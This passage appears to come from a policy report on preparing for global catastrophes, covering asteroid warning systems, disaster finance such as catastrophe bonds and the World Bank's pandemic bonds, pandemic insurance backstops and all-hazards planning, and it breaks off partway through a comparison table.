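IAWN notified governments two days after the odds of an impact passed its threshold. Gravity determines almost all of an asteroid's motion, so three separate groups could use the same public measurements and get nearly the same answer. The WHO committee that split over COVID-19 in January 2020 had no agreed numerical threshold, and it had to use a few weeks of incomplete reports to judge how easily a new virus spread.

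Countries also have less reason to hide an asteroid than an outbreak, because reporting an outbreak can hurt their trade, while reporting an asteroid does them no harm. Hiding an asteroid would also be nearly impossible, because anyone with a good enough telescope can look. Chinese, Russian and American astronomers all took part in IAWN's meeting on 2024 YR4.

That cooperation might break down over a decision to deflect an asteroid. If a spacecraft pushed the asteroid too weakly, it could still hit the Earth, but in a different country. That country might then blame whoever launched the mission. A legal group within SMPAG is studying liability and the duty to act, but in February 2025 its coordinator no longer had secure funding.

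Health officials could copy parts of this system by agreeing on thresholds before an outbreak, having several teams analyse the same data, and publishing the data as they arrive. But a single threshold would work less well for disease, because early case counts depend on how many people a country tests. The 2025 alert was also an easy test of the system, because nobody had to close a border, evacuate a city or pay for a spacecraft.

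### Spending on asteroids and pandemics

The table compares American spending in the early 2020s with the expected losses calculated earlier. The pandemic programmes also cover some other health emergencies, so the comparison is approximate.

| | Asteroids | Pandemics |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly US spending on preparedness | NASA: roughly $150 million to $300 million | Health agencies: about $4 billion, including almost $1 billion for the medical stockpile |
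| Example of a large project | DART: about $325 million in total | Proposed reserve vaccine factories: $60 billion, then $5 billion a year |
| Expected annual loss, as a share of consumption | 0.0002%, for objects over 1 km | 0.04% to 0.33% |

The United States spent roughly 13 to 27 times as much on pandemics as on asteroids, but the expected loss from pandemics is at least 200 times the expected loss from asteroids. The estimate of asteroid losses leaves out smaller objects, and including them would narrow the gap, but the estimate is probably too high for large ones.

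This is an argument for spending more on pandemics rather than less on asteroids. The early search cost perhaps $50 million over a decade and found most of the asteroids that could cause a global catastrophe. Few other preparations have been as cost-effective. The next stage is more expensive. NEO Surveyor has a development budget of about $1.2 billion, and this stage will mostly find objects that would devastate a region rather than the world.

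### Short warnings and the response on the ground

Surveys have found under 1% of the small asteroids that could destroy a city or injure people across it. Astronomers discovered 2024 YR4, for example, only after it had passed Earth. If a similar object had been on a collision course that week, there might have been no warning. The Chelyabinsk asteroid came from the direction of the Sun, where ground-based telescopes cannot look.

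Even a short warning would be useful. Astronomers have spotted about a dozen tiny asteroids a few hours before they hit the atmosphere. Flying glass caused most of the injuries at Chelyabinsk, so an hour's notice to stay away from windows would have prevented many of them.

Small asteroids also fade quickly, sometimes before astronomers can determine whether they will hit. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (2026) warns that following such objects may require space telescopes. If 2024 YR4 had still had a 3% chance of hitting the Earth when it faded, governments would have depended mainly on the Webb telescope, since Hubble could not point at it. Without Webb, they would have had to wait until 2028 for more observations, which would have been too late to prepare a deflection mission, according to *2024 YR4* (2026).

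A deflection mission would have been physically possible. 2024 YR4 has about a fifteenth of the volume of Dimorphos, so a spacecraft like DART might have changed its speed by about 4 centimetres per second, if the asteroid stayed intact. Four years before impact, that change would shift the asteroid's position at arrival by roughly 15,000 kilometres, which is ample, but one year before, it would shift it by under 4,000. Agencies that began to design a spacecraft in 2028 could easily have used up the time the deflection needed to work, so a spacecraft already built and in storage would be more useful than a better one that had only been designed.

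If deflection fails, the remaining option is to move people, and preparations for that are much weaker. Ravan and colleagues note that most disaster agencies have not planned for impacts. The Sendai Framework, the UN's main agreement on reducing disaster risk for 2015 to 2030, does not mention rare, high-consequence events. Ravan and colleagues recommend adding asteroids to existing disaster management systems, such as the UN and European Commission's shared platform for coordinating international help. They also want governments to map the dams, nuclear plants and transport lines that an impact could damage.

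The 2025 alert did not test any of this, because the odds of impact never came near the 10% at which planning on the ground should begin. The possible impact points ran from the eastern Pacific across northern South America and Africa to South Asia. Many countries along that path have less money for evacuation and rescue than the European ones in the 2021 exercise. The UN notified their delegations on space affairs, and each government would have had to pass the notice on to the officials who run evacuations.

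## Insurance, disaster funds and other money arranged in advance

Governments often start looking for money to evacuate a coast, buy vaccines or rebuild a city only after disaster strikes. They can take it from other budgets, which may leave hospitals short of supplies. They can also borrow, which can take months, or wait for aid. *Pre-arranged finance* is money whose source and release conditions are fixed before a disaster. It settles who will pay and can make the money arrive sooner, though it doesn't directly reduce the damage.

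### Matching the money to the loss

Most advice on disaster finance starts from *risk layering*, which means using different sources of money for losses of different sizes. In *Disaster risk financing and contingent credit*, Clarke and Mahul (2011) modelled crop losses in India, cyclones in Fiji and earthquakes in Costa Rica. They concluded that governments should often use reserves for the smallest losses, *contingent credit* (a loan agreed in advance) for the middle ones, and insurance for the largest.

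To see why, suppose that each dollar in a reserve costs the government 5 cents a year, because the money could have earned more elsewhere, and that an insurer charges twice what it expects to pay out.

| How often the government needs the dollar | Yearly cost with a reserve | Yearly cost with insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Every 3 years | 5 + 33 = 38 cents | 67 cents |
| Every 20 years | 5 + 5 = 10 cents | 10 cents |
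| Every 50 years | 5 + 2 = 7 cents | 4 cents |

A reserve fund costs the same to hold however rarely the government uses it, while an insurance premium is lower when a claim is less likely. Contingent credit fits between the two, because it costs little to keep open but the government must repay whatever it draws.

The World Bank offers a credit line that countries can arrange in advance, and its *IBRD Financial Products* describes the credit line as covering both natural and health disasters. Costa Rica was the first country to draw on one, after an earthquake in 2009. In 2020, Colombia and the Dominican Republic together drew about $400 million to respond to COVID-19.

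Reserves are also politically vulnerable. The World Bank's *Disaster Risk Financing* warns that when a few years without major disasters leave a surplus in the fund, legislatures readily divert its yearly budget to more visible projects. Money for insurance is harder to divert because the contract binds the government for a fixed number of years.

### One bond from issue to payout

A *catastrophe bond* lets a government buy insurance from investors. In April 2024, the World Bank sold 15 investors a $150 million bond covering Jamaica for four hurricane seasons (World Bank, 2024). It also signed a matching insurance contract with Jamaica, which paid the premium. The investors would get their $150 million back at the end of 2027 unless a bad enough storm came first, in which case some or all of it would go to Jamaica. In return for this risk, they earned 7%, or $10.5 million, a year on top of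 ordinary interest.

The bond had a *parametric trigger*, a rule that releases money when a measured quantity passes a set value, so nobody had to inspect damaged buildings before Jamaica was paid. The contract divided the island and the sea around it into boxes, each with a threshold for the air pressure at a storm's centre. Lower pressure generally means stronger winds. If a storm crossed a box with a central pressure below that box's threshold, Jamaica would receive at least 30% of the money, and a larger share at lower pressures.

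Artemis, a trade news site, reported that the modelled chance of a payout was 2.34% a year, or about once in 43 years, and that investors could expect to lose an average of 1.5% of their money annually. For each dollar of cover, Jamaica was therefore paying 7 cents a year for an expected return of 1.5 cents. By the method in the table above, a reserve would have cost slightly less, at 6.5 cents. But Jamaica would first have had to save $150 million, and storms would have kept coming while it did.

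Hurricane Beryl passed just south of Jamaica in July 2024 and caused about $200 million in damage, but the country's catastrophe bond paid nothing. According to Meenan's *Hurricane Beryl*, it would have paid at least $45 million if the storm had passed 15 kilometres further north or its pressure had been 10 millibars lower. Michael Bennett, who ran the World Bank's catastrophe bonds, defended the trigger in Fortune's *Hurricane Beryl didn’t trigger a catastrophe bond* (2024), saying that the parameter was the substance of the contract, not fine print. Bretton Woods Project's *Jamaica’s World Bank-brokered catastrophe bond fails to pay* (2024) later said the lack of a payout raised "grave questions" about the bond's design.

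The dispute is about *basis risk*, the chance that a payout does not match the need. Meenan argues that the trigger worked, because Beryl was only about the fifth most costly storm to hit Jamaica in 25 years, while the bond was meant for events expected once in 40 years. Jamaica also received $26.9 million from a Caribbean insurance pool and could have borrowed $207 million from a credit line that it apparently left untouched. He also notes that the finance ministry had not said it expected a payout, though that is weaker evidence because the ministry had chosen the bond and had reason to defend it. He is mostly right about Beryl, but there will always be disputes under a rule that lets a difference of 10 millibars change the payout by $45 million.

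Hurricane Melissa struck on 28 October 2025 and met the conditions for a payout. An independent firm checked the storm's path and pressure, and nine days after landfall it confirmed that Jamaica would receive the full $150 million. The money arrived on 1 December, 34 days after the storm. By then Jamaica had paid roughly $16 million in premiums.

The other layers of Jamaica's disaster funding worked too. The World Bank's *Jamaica preparedness delivers after devastating hurricane* (2025) reports almost $92 million from the Caribbean pool and a credit line of up to $84 million. The prime minister said the country could draw on as much as $1.5 billion in all. But an early estimate put the physical damage at $8.8 billion, so the bond covered less than 2% of it. Such money can pay for the first weeks of relief but not for rebuilding the country.

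Jamaica arranged a larger bond in May 2026. The World Bank's *Third Catastrophe Bond for Jamaica* (2026) reports a size of $200 million and a premium of 6.75% a year. The premium is 2.7 times the expected payout, down from 4.7 times in 2024. The number of investors rose from 15 to 25, even though holders of the previous bond had lost their whole investment in it. That loss was tiny in a market worth $47 billion in 2024, so it is weak evidence of how investors would react if many bonds caused losses at once.

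### The Philippine bonds and Mexico's disaster fund

The Philippines bought similar protection in 2019, with $150 million of cover for typhoons and $75 million for earthquakes over three years. For typhoons, the trigger was a computer model's estimate of the damage, based on the storm's measured track and strength. Such a model can account for what lies in the storm's path, but people outside the modelling firm find it harder to check than a pressure reading.

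The bond paid nothing after Typhoon Goni in 2020, despite Goni's extreme winds at landfall. After Typhoon Rai killed about 400 people in December 2021, the bond paid $52.5 million, or 35% of the typhoon cover. Rai caused roughly $1 billion of damage, so this payout was also small compared with the loss.

Mexico relied mainly on a reserve. Its Natural Disaster Fund, FONDEN, was set up in the 1990s and paid for repairs to public buildings, roads and poor people's homes. The law required about 0.4% of the federal budget to be set aside each year for FONDEN and related funds. Municipalities qualified when an event passed a technical threshold, such as a certain amount of rain in a day.

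The economists Alejandro del Valle, Alain de Janvry and Elisabeth Sadoulet used that rule to test whether the money helped. They compared municipalities just above the rainfall threshold with others just below it, which had almost the same weather. From the brightness of lights at night, they estimated that local economic activity was 2% to 4% higher in the following year where FONDEN paid. This is some of the best evidence for any of these instruments, although it concerns heavy rain rather than extreme disasters.

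In October 2020, Mexico's Congress voted to abolish more than 100 public trust funds, including FONDEN. President Andrés Manuel López Obrador said the trusts were opaque and corrupt, and supporters wanted to spend their money on the pandemic. The government still pays for disasters from its yearly budget, but it can no longer save unspent money in the fund for a worse year.

Mexico had also bought a catastrophe bond in March 2020, which remained in force after FONDEN ended. The bond paid $62.5 million when Hurricane Otis struck Acapulco in October 2023, but the damage exceeded $10 billion, so it was no replacement for FONDEN. Still, Mexico's experience supports the World Bank's point that governments find it easier to empty a reserve than to cancel a contract, and it suggests that a pandemic can use up money meant for other disasters.

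### The pandemic bonds

The World Bank tried to apply the same idea to disease. The West African Ebola epidemic had shown how slowly donors send money, so in 2016 the Bank launched the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility (PEF) for the world's poorest countries. The PEF had a cash fund for smaller outbreaks. In 2017 the Bank added insurance of up to $425 million for larger ones, through bonds and similar contracts called swaps. Donor countries paid the premiums.

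The insurance covered six kinds of virus, including coronaviruses. World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists the conditions for a payout for COVID-19:

- At least 12 weeks had passed since the start of the outbreak.
- There had been at least 250 cases, and laboratories had confirmed more than 20% of them.
- At least 250 people had died in countries eligible to borrow from the World Bank.
- More than one country had at least 20 deaths.
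- Cases in the eligible countries were growing exponentially.

The 12 weeks, counted from 31 December 2019, ended on 24 March 2020, almost two weeks after WHO called the outbreak a pandemic. Growth first met the test in the period beginning on 31 March. The independent firm calculating it needed two weeks of data, so it announced the result only in mid-April. On 27 April the PEF's steering body divided $195.84 million among 64 countries, and the last of the money reached them by the end of September.

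The payout of about $196 million was the most the contracts allowed for a coronavirus. One class of bonds and swaps paid its full $150 million, and the other paid a sixth of its $275 million. The 64 countries received an average of about $3 million each. By then, the World Bank Group had promised up to $160 billion to fight COVID-19, more than 800 times the payout.

Critics had attacked the insurance's design before COVID-19. An Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018 killed more than 2,200 people, but the insurance paid nothing because too few people died in neighbouring Uganda. Olga Jonas, a former World Bank economist, wrote in *Nature* in 2019 that the bonds were "designed to fail". The PEF's cash fund sent $61.4 million for that outbreak and the one before it. Unlike the insurance, the fund needed only the steering body's approval to pay, and it sent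 the money within days.

The World Bank defends the timing of the payout on the grounds that the poorest countries had only 4,653 reported cases, or 0.62% of the world total, when the outbreak met all the conditions for it. Artemis notes that they had 35,195 by 24 April, three days before the steering body divided the money, though that was still only 1.34% of the world total. The low counts are a weaker defence than they seem, because those countries were testing very few people. The Bank also overlooks how much more money helps when it arrives early, since infections can double within days.

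Donors paid $107.2 million in premiums and the insurance paid out almost twice that, which is the other defence of the PEF. But one payout does not show that the price was fair, because the PEF happened to be running when the worst pandemic in a century arrived. In most three-year periods it would have paid nothing. The World Bank let the insurance lapse in July 2020 and closed the PEF in April 2021.

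The Jamaican bond worked better partly because forecasters can estimate a hurricane's pressure within hours, whereas early case counts in an epidemic are unreliable. A more basic problem is that these bonds pay out only after measurable harm has occurred. Governments need cash right after a storm, but in an epidemic the best time to spend it is before anyone can prove that the outbreak will be large.

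### Why pandemic business losses are hard to insure

Life insurance policies generally cover pandemics, and insurers mostly coped with claims for COVID-19 deaths because the virus killed mainly older people. Disputes arose over business interruption insurance, which replaces income when a firm has to close. Insurers wrote most of these policies for fires and storms. American regulators found that 83% of policies excluded viruses, and American courts mostly sided with insurers. The UK Supreme Court largely sided with policyholders in a test case, because many British policies had looser wording.

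Richter and Wilson (2020) give two reasons why such losses may be uninsurable. Wilson worked for an insurer, which had an interest in that conclusion, but the first reason follows from simple mathematics.

Insurance works because the average of many separate losses is more predictable than any single loss. Suppose that an insurer covers n similar firms. Each firm's loss has a variance of s², a measure of how widely it can differ from the expected loss, and each pair of losses has a correlation of r. Adding up the n variances and the n(n − 1) links between different firms, then dividing by n², gives the variance of the average loss:

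s²/n + (1 − 1/n)rs².

The first part shrinks as the insurer adds firms. The second part grows towards rs² and never goes away. Taking the square root gives the standard deviation, the typical distance from the expected average:

| Firms insured | r = 0 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00s | 1.00s |
| 10 | 0.32s | 0.61s |
| 100 | 0.10s | 0.55s |
| 10,000 | 0.01s | 0.55s |

If s is $50,000 and the insurer covers 10,000 firms, the average loss typically differs from its expected value by $500 when losses are independent, but by about $27,400 when the correlation is 0.3. To cover a year two standard deviations worse than expected, the insurer needs capital of $1,000 per firm in the first case and almost $55,000 in the second. Adding another million firms would barely reduce the second figure.

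These are *correlated losses*. A hurricane also hits many neighbours at once, but an insurer can use premiums from Japan to help cover claims in Florida. COVID-19 closed restaurants in both places, so insuring businesses in different regions gave less protection.

The second reason is what Richter and Wilson call *external moral hazard*. Ordinary moral hazard means people take more risks when somebody else will pay. Here the government decides whether to close businesses, and it may find closing them easier if insurers will cover the cost. Politicians may also pressure insurers to pay claims that their contracts exclude. In 2020, legislators in eight American states introduced bills to require this.

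Event organisers can face a similar temptation. Wimbledon had pandemic cover and cancelled its 2020 tennis tournament, while the French Open had none and postponed. Richter and Wilson suggest that insurance may explain the difference, though grass courts are also much harder to use in autumn.

Lack of demand was a problem too. In 2018 the reinsurer Munich Re helped launch PathogenRX, a policy that covered business losses from epidemics, but nobody bought it. Firms may have underestimated the danger, found the premium too high or expected the government to rescue them.

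### Proposals for a state backstop

A government can absorb losses that would bankrupt an insurer, because it can borrow in a bad year and repay over decades. Several proposals from 2020 therefore called for insurers to pay the first losses and the state to pay the rest.

Lloyd's, the London insurance market, proposed a shared reinsurer called Black Swan Re in July 2020. Insurers would sell firms cover against business interruption from catastrophes such as pandemics, and pay part of the premiums into the reinsurer's pool. If a disaster emptied the pool, a government guarantee would pay the remaining claims. Lloyd's meant the scheme to cover several kinds of systemic disaster, so it would have been closer to all-hazards protection than to a pandemic-only policy.

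Britain already had a model for a pandemic insurance pool in Pool Re, which insurers and the government created in 1993 after terrorist bombings in London. Pool Re has paid its claims for three decades without using its Treasury guarantee. But a bomb damages a few streets, and other policyholders' premiums can pay for the repairs. A pandemic pool would have far more claims at once, so its government guarantee would probably be the main source of money rather than a last resort.

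The American insurer Chubb proposed a $1.15 trillion programme, with the federal government carrying most of the risk. The legal scholar Steven Schwarcz considers how to raise that much from investors in *Using risk securitization to ensure against pandemic-related risk*, published by the Global Solutions Initiative. Under his plan, governments would require firms to buy pandemic insurance, and catastrophe bonds would protect the insurers. If investors didn't buy enough of the bonds, governments could buy the rest or guarantee part of the losses, such as the first 10%. He suggests starting with a small trial. He thinks the PEF wasn't a proper test of the market because donors paid its premiums.

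Chubb's figure is more than 100 times the $10.3 billion of new catastrophe bonds that investors bought in 2017, a record at the time. Schwarcz replies that the world's bond markets hold about $106 trillion. He also argues that catastrophe bonds for pandemics would attract investors because recessions do not cause pandemics. But pandemics can cause recessions, as he partly concedes, so investors would lose money on the bonds just as their other investments fell, and they would want high returns for taking that risk.

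The cost to taxpayers is another objection. Marani and colleagues initially estimated that a pandemic like COVID-19 would occur once every 59 years on average. If each one used up the whole $1.15 trillion, the expected cost would be about $19 billion a year. Premiums could in principle cover this, but a government under pressure from business would be tempted to charge less, and taxpayers would make up the difference.

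A guarantee could also make firms prepare less and insurers sell cover carelessly. Both problems shrink if firms and insurers bear part of every loss. It is harder to stop a government's lockdown decisions from changing the size of the payouts. Tying payouts to something other than local restrictions, such as a national measure of excess deaths, would help, but the payouts would match each firm's losses less closely.

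Supporters of a government insurance backstop argue that governments rescue businesses anyway, so a backstop would at least set the rules and collect premiums first. This is a good argument, but few firms may buy cover if they expect a rescue, and compulsory premiums would work much like a tax. For pandemics, a prearranged wage-support scheme funded by ordinary taxes would probably give firms most of the same protection with less paperwork. The case for a backstop is stronger for disasters that hit fewer firms, because insurers can then assess individual claims.

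### Fujita and Yamashiki's international fund

Some events are too rare for insurers or national plans to cover. *Prioritization of Different Kinds of Natural Disasters and Low-Probability, High-Consequence Events* (Fujita and Yamashiki, 2022) proposes an international arrangement for asteroid impacts, enormous volcanic eruptions and extreme climate disasters.

Under one proposal, a treaty would set each government's and institution's contribution to a shared fund. The fund would issue several catastrophe bonds and pay out when damage passed a preset threshold. Governments would write the legal framework, companies would develop and sell insurance, and universities would estimate the risks. An international database would collect past cases and countermeasures, and each country would set clear standards for approving new kinds of insurance.

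Fujita and Yamashiki's most original suggestion is to add a layer to the diagram Clarke and Mahul used for disaster finance. The top layer is usually donor aid, which covers the rarest and most severe losses. They argue that beyond a certain point planners stop considering an event at all, so they add a "prioritization assessment" above donor aid. This would require the world to identify such threats, study them and decide how to prepare. Fujita and Yamashiki also use the term for the fund itself, so it is unclear whether the assessment is a research programme, a fund or both.

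The journal received the paper on 31 January 2020, the day after WHO declared an international emergency, so it was not a response to the pandemic. It groups epidemics with earthquakes and floods as frequent disasters that are "never global in scale". COVID-19 soon disproved this, but the claim was still in the paper when the journal accepted it in December 2021. One of the paper's two models, Mexico's FONDEN, had meanwhile lost its political support.

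The plan does not specify the size of the fund, a threshold or a method for dividing the cost. Its loss estimates cannot supply these details, because some appear to give amounts in yen as dollars. Governments have struggled for years to finish a pandemic agreement, so they are unlikely to agree quickly on a treaty that makes them pay into an asteroid fund.

The bonds would also be poor value for the rarest events. Nugent and colleagues' simulation implies a 0.009% chance each year that an asteroid of 140 metres or more hits Earth. If investors demanded a margin of only 1% a year to cover it, the price would be about 110 times the expected loss. A government with good credit could instead borrow after the impact and pay nothing beforehand. The research and the database are more promising, because they are cheap and would be useful even if nobody created the fund. The asteroid surveys are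 a good precedent, since they removed much of the uncertainty for a few million dollars a year.

### The Pandemic Fund and money for the first day

Governments created one new fund after COVID-19, the Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank has hosted since 2022. It makes grants to improve disease surveillance, laboratories and the health workforce in poorer countries. It pays mainly for preparing for outbreaks, whereas the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility (PEF) could pay only for responding to them.

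| Funding round | Amount | Notes |
|---|---|---|
| First, 2023 | About $338 million | 37 countries |
| Second, 2024 | $547 million | Includes $129 million sped up for countries affected by mpox |
| Third, February 2026 | $499.6 million | 20 projects |
| Fourth, open until March 2027 | Up to $244 million | For countries with high risk and large gaps |

The Pandemic Fund's first three rounds of grants total almost $1.4 billion and, according to Pandemic Fund (2026), support 67 projects in 128 countries. WHO and the World Bank estimated in 2022 that poorer countries needed an extra $10.5 billion a year in outside money to prepare properly, so the grants have covered less than a twentieth of the need since then. Pandemic Fund (2026) reports that requests in those rounds came to more than six times the money available.

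The fund says its third round is "mobilizing" over $4 billion more from governments and partners. That probably overstates its effect, because some partners would have spent the money anyway.

The fourth round has stricter rules about who can apply. It is for countries that have not yet had a grant of their own, and the fund chose them with a new measure of risk and need. Each country has an amount set aside in advance, so weak governments no longer have to compete with stronger ones at writing applications. fundsforNGOs says that projects last three years and must include money from other sources. The poorest applicants could find it hard to raise that money.

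Donors have pledged less than the Pandemic Fund sought. Devex's *Pandemic Fund secures nearly half of its $2 billion target* reported pledges of $982 million after a fundraising event in Brazil in 2024. Since the fund depends on voluntary pledges, its income is most at risk when donors are short of money.

None of this guarantees cash on the day an emergency begins. In 2020, rich countries could sign contracts for vaccines that did not yet exist, while COVAX, the scheme that bought vaccines for poorer countries, was still raising money. In 2021, the Independent Panel called for a facility that could pay out $50 billion to $100 billion at short notice, but nothing close to that size exists.

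Smaller funding arrangements also exist. Gavi, which buys vaccines for poorer countries, has a First Response Fund of up to $500 million and used it in 2024 to buy mpox vaccine. In September 2026 the British government backed a World Bank "Day Zero" framework for pandemic finance, according to a government statement on Newsroom America.

The PEF's record suggests that a committee should be able to release the first few million dollars on its own judgement, as with the PEF's cash fund, because early case counts are too poor for a strict formula. Some of that money will go to outbreaks that would have died out anyway, but the waste would be small compared with the harm of waiting 12 weeks. Larger sums need firmer rules, or the fund could be empty when a serious pandemic arrives.

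### What would still pay in a global disaster

Most disaster finance relies on people outside the affected area being unharmed and able to pay. After a hurricane in Jamaica, investors in Zurich and donors in Washington can still pay. That would be less likely in a severe pandemic, and least likely after a volcanic eruption or asteroid impact that ruined harvests worldwide.

| Arrangement | Could it cover any hazard? | What happens if donors and insurers are hit too |
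|---|---|---|
| National reserve | Yes, if the law allows it | Works until it runs out, if the savings hold their value |
| Contingent credit | Many hazards, including disease | Depends on the lender, and many countries may draw at once |
| Regional insurance pool | Only the hazards in its policies | Could fail if most members claim together |
| Catastrophe bond already sold | Only the hazards in its contract | Should still pay, because investors have already handed over the money |
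| New catastrophe bonds | In principle | Investors may leave or charge much more |
| Donor grants | Yes | Likely to shrink |
| Pause in debt payments | Depends on the clause | Works without new money, but lenders lose income |
| State backstop | Yes, if written that way | Only as reliable as the state's ability to borrow |

Contingent credit looks like the best way to prepare for all kinds of disaster in countries that can afford to repay it. In 2020, two countries drew twice as much from it as the PEF's insurance paid to 64 countries, and they didn't have to wait for cases to grow exponentially. The World Bank could lend heavily that year because it could still borrow cheaply. In a worse disaster, the countries that back the Bank might need the money themselves.

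Pausing a country's debt payments provides relief without anyone having to find new cash. Grenada's bonds had a clause letting it postpone payments after a severe hurricane, which it used after Hurricane Beryl in 2024. Barbados has issued debt with a similar clause for pandemics. A broader clause could cover any disaster above a certain size. However, the relief from a pause is limited to the payments the country was about to make, and the country still owes the debt.

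Grants are the most vulnerable to cuts, even though the poorest countries, which can least afford more debt, need them most. Donors can cut back even without a catastrophe. Geo News' *World Bank aims to match record $100bn funding round for poorest nations* (2026) reports that many contributors to the Bank's fund for the poorest countries already face tight budgets, and loans are replacing some health grants. An international fund like the one Fujita and Yamashiki propose would be safer if donors paid in early instead of promising to pay when a catastrophe happened.

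Even if money arrives on time, it can only buy goods that are available. During the shortage of masks and ventilators in early 2020, extra spending mostly determined which buyers got them and raised prices. The same would happen with grain if harvests failed worldwide, so governments also need stocks of goods and the capacity to make more.

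## Institutions that prepare for any hazard

*All-hazards readiness* means building stocks and spare capacity that are useful in many kinds of disaster, rather than preparing for one in particular. Emergency managers have long planned this way for floods, fires and storms. Researchers disagree about how well the approach extends to global catastrophes, and some governments have recently moved toward it while others have moved away.

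### The case for planning across hazards

*A new “all-hazards” approach for reducing multiple catastrophic threats* (Sepasspour, 2023) argues that nuclear weapons, pandemics, climate change and space weather look like separate threats but share drivers such as geopolitical competition, economic growth and new technology. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *All-Hazards Policy for Global Catastrophic Risk* adds that governments often deal with one risk at a time and so miss measures that would reduce several.

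Different hazards have more in common in the damage they do than in their causes. Rivalry between countries does not cause eruptions or solar storms, so shared causes are a weak reason to prepare for natural hazards alongside other threats. *No Place to Hide* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026) groups global catastrophes largely by their effects. A nuclear war, a very large eruption or an asteroid could fill the upper atmosphere with particles that block sunlight, which would cool the Earth and ruin harvests. A solar storm, a worldwide cyberattack or a pandemic so deadly that people stopped going to work could cut off electricity across a continent. A government that has planned for failed harvests is therefore partly prepared for any of the first three, even if it thought an asteroid too unlikely to plan for.

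Planning for each hazard separately can lead a government to reject a good investment. Suppose a national food reserve costs $100 million a year and reduces expected annual losses from eruptions by $50 million, from war by $40 million and from pandemics by $30 million. An agency responsible for only one of these hazards would reject the reserve, although the total benefit is $120 million. But if making the reserve suitable for all three hazards makes it a quarter less effective against each, the benefit falls to $90 million and the reserve is no longer worth its cost. Much of the dispute over all-hazards planning is about how much effectiveness is lost in this way.

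For *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023), the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction and the International Science Council, a federation of scientific bodies, asked experts which hazards from a standard list of 302 could grow into global catastrophes. The analysis used 254 of their responses. All 26 people who judged international armed conflict thought it could escalate, while those who judged flash floods split 38 to 39. The ten hazards with the most agreement included deadly pandemics, volcanic gases, nuclear winter and the disruption of infrastructure.

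Stauffer and colleagues then looked for features that these hazards share. Many of the hazards cross borders, spread from one system to another, overwhelm the usual emergency services and weaken the trust that countries need in order to cooperate. They argue that governments that organise around these features will also be readier for hazards that nobody has listed yet.

The survey is not strong evidence for this, because respondents were probably thinking of smaller disasters. Harmful algal blooms made the top ten and asteroids did not, although the paper defines a global catastrophe as one that could kill at least a tenth of the world's population or change humanity's future course. Some of the features are also shared by fewer hazards than the argument requires, since eruptions don't multiply as viruses do.

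### What RAND found for the US government

In 2022, the US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act. It requires the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to assess the risks over the next 30 years, write a strategy for protecting civilians and test that strategy in a national exercise. The department commissioned the assessment from the research organisation RAND.

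RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) covers six threats: artificial intelligence, asteroids and comets, climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. It is based on a search of unclassified research.

| Threat | Estimated likelihood | Expected change in risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | Deeply uncertain | Increasing, by an unknown amount |
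| Asteroid of about 300 m | Every 100,000 years | Constant or decreasing |
| Warming of more than 4°C | Under 1% | Increasing |
| Nuclear war | From negligible to over 80% this century | Increasing |
| Severe pandemic | No figure given | Increasing |
| Supervolcano (8 on the explosivity index) | Every 15,000 years | Constant |

Scientists can estimate frequencies with much confidence only for asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions. The other risks depend on human decisions. RAND's assessment of pandemics is also less firm than the table suggests. Willis and colleagues expect outbreaks to become larger and more frequent because people travel more and biotechnology is spreading. But detection and vaccines are also improving, so they say it is unclear how much the overall risk is rising.

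Threats can be sorted by how far the damage would spread and how good the evidence is. Small asteroids, stronger hurricanes and the local effects of a supervolcano are regional and fairly well understood, so FEMA and other existing agencies could start preparing for them now. Improving evacuation and civil defence for a small asteroid strike would also help near a supervolcano or after a limited nuclear attack. For threats that are global or poorly understood, governments would need new methods and stronger institutions.

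They advise planners to build a portfolio that combines general and specific capacities and favours measures that address several risks. Planners should test it against many scenarios and choose what performs acceptably in most of them, even if another plan would be best in the most likely one. The British health department instead planned for one version of influenza.

A literature review cannot show whether any of these measures would work, and some of the advice is too general to act on. One recommended measure for asteroids, for example, is to increase "human civilization's resilience", which doesn't tell a local official what to buy or practise. The assessment was also only the first task Congress set, and the strategy and the exercise are harder.

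### Why some preparations have to be specific

RAND's list of measures gives good reason not to rely on general capacity, because almost none of the measures for preventing one threat would prevent another. A spacecraft can deflect an asteroid, safer laboratories can prevent some pandemics, and there is no credible way to stop a supervolcano. The nearest exception is easing international tension, which would make nuclear war less likely and perhaps biological attacks too. The measures overlap after prevention has failed. For instance, RAND lists evacuation for asteroids, nuclear war and supervolcanoes.

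A government that invested only in general capacities would therefore be good at limiting damage but poor at preventing it. It would also miss some of the best bargains, such as asteroid surveys and reserve vaccine factories, because each helps with only one kind of disaster.

General plans can also hide a lack of preparation. British officials described the 2011 influenza strategy as adaptable to other diseases, but nobody had to show how. A specific plan is easier to check because an outsider can ask, for example, how many tests a laboratory can process in a day. General offices may also lack specialists. CSER, the Cambridge centre where Rietveld and colleagues worked, lists a shortage of technical expertise, slow reactions to new issues and "failure of imagination" among the reasons public administrations handle extreme risks badly.

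Planning hazard by hazard, however, favours threats that already have an agency and experts. Rhodes and Kemp, in *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance*, found clusters of international rules on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, climate change and pandemics, though they doubt that many of these work well. For supervolcanoes, asteroids and unknown risks, they found more gaps than effective policy. They may be too hard on asteroid policy, since the warning network performed well in 2025 without a treaty. But there is a real gap for volcanoes, because no global fund exists to prepare for a large eruption. Stauffer and colleagues estimate a one in six chance per century of an eruption of magnitude 7 or more, which they say could reduce the food supply of 1 to 2.9 billion people.

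### Seven capacities against four disasters

The table below compares common emergency capacities across four kinds of disaster. It assumes an asteroid large enough to devastate a region and an eruption at least as large as Tambora's. The entries are judgements based on how each disaster causes damage, since nobody has tested most of these capacities against an asteroid or eruption of this size.

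| Capacity | Severe pandemic | Super-typhoon | Asteroid impact | Very large eruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central command | Essential, for years | Essential, for days to weeks | Essential, probably across borders | Essential, for years |
| Public communication | Essential; people must change their habits for months | Essential; people must move within hours | Essential; the odds may change for months | Essential, first for evacuation and later for rationing |
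| Stockpiles | Masks, tests and medicines | Shelter, clean water and medical kits | Much the same as for a typhoon | The same, plus protection from ash |
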